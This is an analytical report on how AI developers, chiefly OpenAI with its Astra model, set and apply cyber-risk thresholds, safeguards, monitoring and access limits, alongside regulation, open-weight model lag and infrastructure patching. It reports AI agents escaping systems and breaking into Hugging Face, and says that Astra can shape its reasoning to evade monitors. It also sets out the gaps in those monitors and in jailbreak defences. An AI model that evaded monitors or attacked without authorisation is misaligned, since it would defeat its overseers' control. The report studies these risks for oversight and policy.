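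OpenAI has two possible defences based on the framework's wording. One is that the duty to halt never applied to the large run that restarted on 28 August. The framework ties the halt to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not say that Astra had done so until 1 September. In the same announcement, it declared the safeguards good enough for release, so on this reading the duty began and ended that day.

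That defence would make the promise almost worthless, because a company could always postpone the formal rating until its safeguards were ready. The framework calls for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" Critical and for added safeguards during their development, although it does not repeat the word "halt" there.

The other, better defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. By August it had written rules on isolation, encryption and monitoring, and was stopping work that broke them. If those rules were the Critical standard, development could continue under them. But OpenAI has not published anything it calls its Critical standard, so this defence depends on taking the company's word that the rules were complete and strict enough.

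The partial pauses therefore followed the instruction's purpose more closely than its wording. They kept the riskiest work off systems that agents had recently escaped from, and delayed OpenAI's work. A full stop would also have blocked the tests that showed whether the new controls worked. The framework makes no exception for safety testing, though it could have.

Other companies did not follow. Anthropic told reporters that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

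### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to guard against people using the model for an attack and against the model attacking something without permission. For the first danger, it worked from three catastrophic scenarios it wants to prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. However, OpenAI does not describe any test of Astra on industrial equipment.

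In the most quoted test of the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber "jailbreak" attempts, prompts written to trick a model into helping, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier models, so they were bound to work better on those models. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking system it had not used in training.

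A company can't rely on refusals alone, since a refusal rate of 91.5% would still be weak protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance over ten attempts would be more than 99%. These figures are rough illustrations because real attempts are not independent: a trick that fails once will often fail again, and a trick that works can be reused.

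OpenAI therefore adds safeguards that don't depend on the model's own behaviour. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can hold back an answer while a second system checks it. Two other systems scan the conversation, and the stricter one blocks anything in a forbidden category. Accounts that look risky get a more cautious version of Astra or lose access.

The results of testing all these layers together are more encouraging, though harder to interpret. Four private companies tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the rules it was held to, found new ways to get help with exploits. OpenAI says it has since taken measures against them. Outside attackers will have more time to search than the testers had.

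None of these figures measures how much a person of modest skill could still achieve with the safeguards in place, which is what Microsoft assesses at the re-rating stage. A refusal rate measures only how often requests are blocked. To measure the remaining uplift, OpenAI would have to give novices the protected model and see how far they got.

**Trusted access** is how OpenAI tries to keep the model useful to defenders. Through a programme called Daybreak Blue, approved organisations and individuals get a version that refuses less. OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand. When asked to build trial exploits, which defenders use to prove that a flaw is real, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak version completed 92%. For the kind of simulated attacks that companies commission against themselves, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.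 But the Daybreak version fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, many of which fall outside what the programme is meant to allow.

Anyone who controls an approved account therefore has most of what makes Astra useful for building exploits. OpenAI requires extra account security for this reason and also restricts access in high-risk jurisdictions. The company acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that its access limits would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own weaknesses.

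For the second danger, an unauthorised attack by the model itself, OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to stay within its instructions. As a backup, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause it. Inside the company, monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something suspicious, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to stop the work. Together, these steps allow up to an hour, which is much less than the 12 hours Astra needed to break into an operating system but far more than the few seconds in which an agent with ready-made exploits took over a server at DIVD, the Dutch security organisation.

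The monitoring has gaps when customers use the model. One developer interface has no such monitoring, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. On another, some requests arrive with nothing linking them, so the system can raise an alert but can't pause the task. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Astra may therefore be harder to catch misbehaving than GPT-5.6 Sol, even if it is less inclined to misbehave.

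### How Anthropic, Google and Meta reached their decisions

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of what the model could do to software. Anthropic did not name a safety level for it in the system card, according to WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Preview system card findings*, a blog post by a company that sells access to AI models. This fits with Anthropic's main policy, which no longer has a cyber threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic softened an earlier promise to pause development when it discovered certain capabilities, and that it was working on new benchmarks for cyber skills.

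Anthropic's approach can work well. The company held back Mythos Preview in April, four months before OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical model, and nobody had to settle the meaning of "many" first. But outsiders have nothing to hold the company to, because no published cyber threshold in its main policy would have prevented it from releasing the model to everyone.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model would be dangerous without safeguards. Despite the name, Google's cyber level, significant help with high-impact attacks, is closer to what Microsoft and OpenAI call High than to OpenAI's Critical. A Google model reaching a "critical" level would therefore be less serious than an OpenAI model doing so.

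Google also uses an early-warning threshold set below the capability level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed this threshold for cyber uplift but had not reached the level, and it began preparing safeguards. This is more informative than "cannot rule out", because it distinguishes a model that may already be dangerous from one whose next version may be. Whether it gives enough warning depends on how far the threshold is below the level, and Mythos Preview's jump in exploit development over Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that capabilities can rise a lot from one model to the next.

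Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the cyber risk that remains after safeguards as "moderate or lower", for a model that people use through a chat window in Meta's own app. It also reports that tests without safeguards could not rule out high risk for chemical and biological weapons. A remaining risk of "moderate" could describe a weak model with few safeguards or a powerful one with many. The powerful model would be much more dangerous if someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak, which is a good reason to publish the rating before safeguards as well.

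### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI's framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

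The last condition prevents the simplest kind of race, because two companies that both had this clause could not use it to go below each other. But a third company with no such policy could still lower the standard for both. If one developer released a model carelessly, every other developer could lower its own standard to just above that one's and still truthfully say that it was more careful than the worst.

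OpenAI did not rely on the clause for Astra, whose safeguards it calls its strongest yet. OpenAI may be tempted to use the clause once a model with similar skills is free to download. Even then, the condition about overall risk should limit the clause's use if the free model is harder for a beginner to use than a subscription to Astra.

Microsoft has no clause of this kind, but its method can have a similar effect earlier, when the company rates a model. Because its baseline moves, a rival's release of an open-weight model can lower the rating of Microsoft's next model. OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, whereas Microsoft would have nothing to announce, since a model rated Medium does not need the extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy goes furthest, because it separates what the company will do by itself from what it would do only if the whole industry did the same.

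### What companies must publish and report

The law has begun to require some of these procedures, mostly by making companies describe them. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template on METR's website, marks which parts of a framework come from the European Union's code of practice and which from California's law. The template covers how a company identifies severe risks, including cyber offence, how it decides that a risk is unacceptable, which safeguards it applies and who is accountable.

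| | Before or at release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a framework, and a report on each new frontier model with a summary of its risk assessments | Tell the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a framework | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Send the framework and a detailed report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Report within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

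The American rules require companies to disclose more to the public than the European code does, but the code requires them to disclose more to the regulator. A company that follows the code sends its full model report to the AI Office and needs to publish a summary only if that would help reduce risk. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show another way that they comply with the AI Act.

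None of these rules specifies where a company must set its cyber threshold or requires it to use levels such as High and Critical. Microsoft's promise to publish a model's risk classification goes further than California's law, which requires a summary of the assessment. The laws affect Microsoft's process mainly by determining which models it screens. A small model specialised in cyber tasks might fall below the computing power at which those laws apply. Only Microsoft's rule on heavily retrained models, or its ordinary AI governance programme, would then cover it.

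California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published framework, so the exact wording of a framework has legal weight. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, but the instruction to halt development is in its older Preparedness Framework. Whether the state could act if OpenAI ignored that instruction probably depends on which document counts. The fines also give companies a reason to write promises that are hard to break. It is easy to tell whether a company has broken a promise to "halt further development", so a lawyer reviewing the next version might well prefer "take appropriate measures".

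California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face caused neither, though it could still qualify under a separate heading for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That heading applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

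## Whether thresholds set by developers can protect infrastructure

A developer's cyber threshold restricts only that developer's own models. It can protect a power station or a hospital only if four premises hold:

1. Dangerous cyber abilities appear first in the models of a few companies.
2. Those companies recognise the abilities and act on them.
3. Restricting access keeps the abilities away from most attackers for a while.
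4. Defenders use that time to make infrastructure harder to attack.

Thresholds can be useful even if they protect infrastructure only temporarily. A six-month delay would help a waterworks a great deal if it used the time to replace default passwords and take its pumps off the internet, but hardly at all if it did neither.

### How long a restriction keeps an ability from attackers

So far, the strongest cyber abilities have appeared first in closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. In July 2026, the British government's UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to let anyone download it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 could not run its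 own code through any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while the leading models did so through 20 on average. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated office network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Researchers can turn such results into a time lag by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model it matches. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated six to seven months from Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, but warned that some models'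 scores rest on only a few tests. The latest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came out on 8 December.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), on short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on cyber ranges | Almost 7 months |
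| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), on three new cyber ranges | 4 months, or 5 until the weights were public |

These figures give a rough idea of how long a restriction delays public access to a model's capabilities. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and Mythos 5 is only modestly better at cyber tasks. By November, anyone could download a model that performs about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. For attacks on networks, then, the delay was about seven months. It may have been longer for building exploits, where Kimi K3 was still far behind in July. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model could match OpenAI's Astra, released in September, between January and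 April 2027.

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models offers less protection than it suggests, because open-weight models can be very cheap to run. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on the range, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, which may be enough against a badly protected target. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the closed models' remaining lead mostly to their reliability over long operations, but reliability matters less to an attacker who loses little by failing and has many possible victims.

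A company can also shorten the lag by releasing its model widely, because more people can then use the model's answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the new model picks up the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members lose business to distilled models, but the mechanism is real. Distillation is a reason to think that giving a model to fifty partners delays attackers more than selling it to everyone with a refusal policy, since far fewer people can collect its answers.

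A restriction may not delay some attackers at all. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says most assessments suggest that China either already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

Most of the developers that determine the length of the lag have not published thresholds for cyberattacks. By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, but Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had not. Z.ai had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI. Among American companies, xAI had no capability threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Anthropic no longer has one in its main policy. A perfect threshold at Microsoft would therefore control when its own customers get an ability, but would have little influence on when everyone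 else does.

### Outside grades for the frameworks

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company will recognise a dangerous ability and act on it, but they can grade what it has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other eleven would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to the field being young.

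Several of the weaknesses bear directly on cyber thresholds:

- All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.
- Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. OpenAI's agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, and no company had yet found weaknesses in deployed cryptography.
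- Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a release.
- Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies than to anyone trying to hold those companies to account. The percentages need some caution because the graders work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their standard from an earlier paper that some of them had written. They also scored whether a commitment was written down, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Several companies have revised their frameworks since.

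Events in 2026 suggest that the scores don't reliably predict how companies behave. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, held back Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold in its main policy, while OpenAI only partly followed its own firm instruction to halt development. In the two most serious cases so far, the companies recognised what they had built and restricted it. This is evidence for the premise, but it rests on only two decisions, and executives at either company could have decided otherwise.

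### What early access for defenders has found and fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the largest early-access programme, has let selected companies and open-source projects search their software for flaws with Mythos models since April 2026. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws in roughly two months. Everyone agrees that defenders can now find flaws in enormous numbers, but they disagree about what happens next.

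VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public list of its findings in open-source software. By early November the list had 37,966 entries, and Anthropic had marked 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed, or about 800 new findings for each fix.

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its count probably makes the programme look worse than it is. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checks the figures against Anthropic's own and accepts some of the criticism, but considers part of it a misreading. The list also omits vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes may matter more to a hospital that runs on Windows, but nobody outside the companies can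 count them.

Even so, there seem to be too few people to check bug reports and fix the flaws. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer service that sends reports to projects that ask for them, without anyone at Anthropic reviewing them first. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) also see repair as the bottleneck.

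Programmes that pay for the repair do better on this measure, though on a smaller scale. Red Hat, IBM's software subsidiary, had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). That is nearly twice as many as Anthropic's list shows.

VulnCheck has found evidence that attackers used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This could mean that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them, or that most of the flaws were of little use to an attacker.

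Almost all of this work concerns ordinary software rather than industrial equipment. Kovacs reports that in October Anthropic announced a programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to people who defend operational technology. Half a year of the head start had passed by then, and the programme is still too new to have a track record.

### How quickly power, water and hospital operators can patch

The industry's reliability rules give American power companies 35 days to assess a new security patch for their more important systems, and another 35 days to install it or write a plan for managing the risk without it. A company can therefore follow the rules and still be exposed for 70 days, or for much longer if it chooses the plan.

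This leaves power companies little time to spare before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on the day of its release, the software's developer takes the customary 90 days to publish a fix, and the power company takes another 70 to install it. The flaw is gone after 160 days, or a little over five months. An open-weight model able to find the same flaw would arrive four to seven months after the closed model. The power company might finish just in time, but only if somebody found the flaw on the first day.

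Water utilities in the United States have had no comparable deadline. Those serving more than 3,300 people must assess their own risks and have an emergency plan. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that over 70% of the utilities it had recently inspected were breaking these basic rules, though they had had years to comply, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

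Delays in patching have already disrupted hospitals. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. When the WannaCry ransomware exploited that flaw 59 days later, it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Scanners and infusion pumps are harder to patch than office computers because the hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to approve the update.

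Infrastructure systems go unpatched partly because of neglect, but also because patching them is difficult. A controller in a treatment plant may run for years without a break, and installing a patch can mean stopping the process it controls. An American nuclear plant normally shuts down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, so a patch that requires a shutdown may have to wait that long. Operational technology typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, according to the US standards agency NIST, and its maker may have stopped writing patches or gone out of business. An engineer who changes a safety system's software may also have to prove again that the system is safe.

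Operators who can't patch a flaw can still make it harder to reach. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) published a week after Mythos Preview appeared, recommends multi-factor authentication, removing unnecessary connections to the internet and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely. These measures don't require a frontier model, and for a small waterworks they would probably do more good than access to one, since attackers have been reaching such places through exposed controllers and weak passwords.

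### The outages of November 2026

Singapore's agency also tells organisations to shorten their patch cycles and to test patches in an isolated environment first. A run of failures in November showed why these two pieces of advice conflict. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency between 11 and 17 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.

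There was no evidence that an attack or an AI system caused any of these failures, or that the failures were connected. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage.

Only the NSA outage has a documented link to AI, and it is indirect. In October, researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

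Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes further and blames AI for the outages in general. The article relies on another outlet's account of what bankers and NSA officials told Congress, which was that organisations were installing too many patches at once. That may well be true of some banks. AI would then be the reason for the hurry, but the failures came from the patches and the old systems underneath them.

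An untested patch can interrupt a utility's service, just as an attack can. Suppose such a patch has a 2% chance of stopping a waterworks for a day, and a successful attack would stop it for a week. Skipping the tests makes sense only if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than about 0.3 percentage points (2% ÷ 7). These figures are invented, but as models shorten the time between a patch's release and a working exploit, skipping tests will make sense for more patches, and utilities will have to accept more outages caused by their own patching.

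### Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers first

**The case for wide access** starts from an advantage that only defenders have. A software company can search its own source code for flaws before selling the product, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. A program contains a limited number of serious flaws, so if companies repair them faster than they add new ones, attackers should eventually find fewer to exploit. Withholding the best models from most defenders wastes this advantage, and attackers will have similar models within about half a year anyway.

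The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

This case depends on three claims: models find real flaws in bulk, developers can fix them centrally, and restrictions do not last. There is good evidence for the claims about finding flaws and about restrictions. The claim about central fixes is true of a browser that updates itself, but much less true of open-source projects with hundreds of unread reports.

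**The argument that attackers gain first** is that they can work backwards from a fix to the flaw before users install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were visible in the public source code but had not yet reached users. In such cases the lag between closed and open models gives no protection, because the weaker model doesn't have to find the flaw. Every fix that a programme like Glasswing produces also gives attackers a hint about the flaw, and the owners who install fixes last bear the risk.

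Meserole expects small water, energy and healthcare operators to be the most exposed as attacks get easier to automate. Papadatos, one of the graders at SaferAI, told The Next Web that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. Even CSIS, which wants as many defenders as possible to have AI tools, expects "severe vulnerability" until those tools are in place, and notes that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings.

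*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", some people's name for the wave of critical flaws announced that month, including those in PHP. Lambert thinks that the effort to repair the internet has only accelerated, and that the strain on emergency responders is a sign that the system is working. Someone running a hospital network that month might have seen the same strain as a sign that attackers were ahead.

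The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different systems. Wide access probably makes browsers, cloud services and phones safer within months, since their makers can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes on most devices themselves. But wide access probably makes old controllers and hospital equipment less safe for several years, unless their owners disconnect them from networks attackers can reach. A company deciding how widely to release a model therefore has to consider which defenders gain, as well as whether defenders gain on balance.

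### What governments did in 2026

The main American measure is an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to CSIS, it calls for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, and begins to make the executive branch a clearinghouse that decides which vulnerabilities to repair first and shares guidance. CSIS supports the review. Thirty days is enough to test a model, but a power company has 35 days just to assess a patch. The review can therefore do little to protect operators unless they hear about the results early and already have people ready to act on them.

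The review also leaves out open models, which no one can withdraw once their weights are released. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework so far covers only certain closed models. Governments can still test open models. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights, but neither institute can make a Chinese company delay a release.

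Other measures deal with the flaws directly. American authorities urged organisations on 17 November to install a fix for a Java vulnerability that a security start-up had found with AI. From September 2026, Europe's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products, including many industrial controllers, to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. These manufacturers are usually the only people able to write the patch.

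Operators have been slower to receive funding. CSIS describes the security rules for American infrastructure as fragmented, and urges Congress to fund work by local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. It wants every organisation to strengthen its defences within a few months, but many small waterworks would first have to hire someone to do it.
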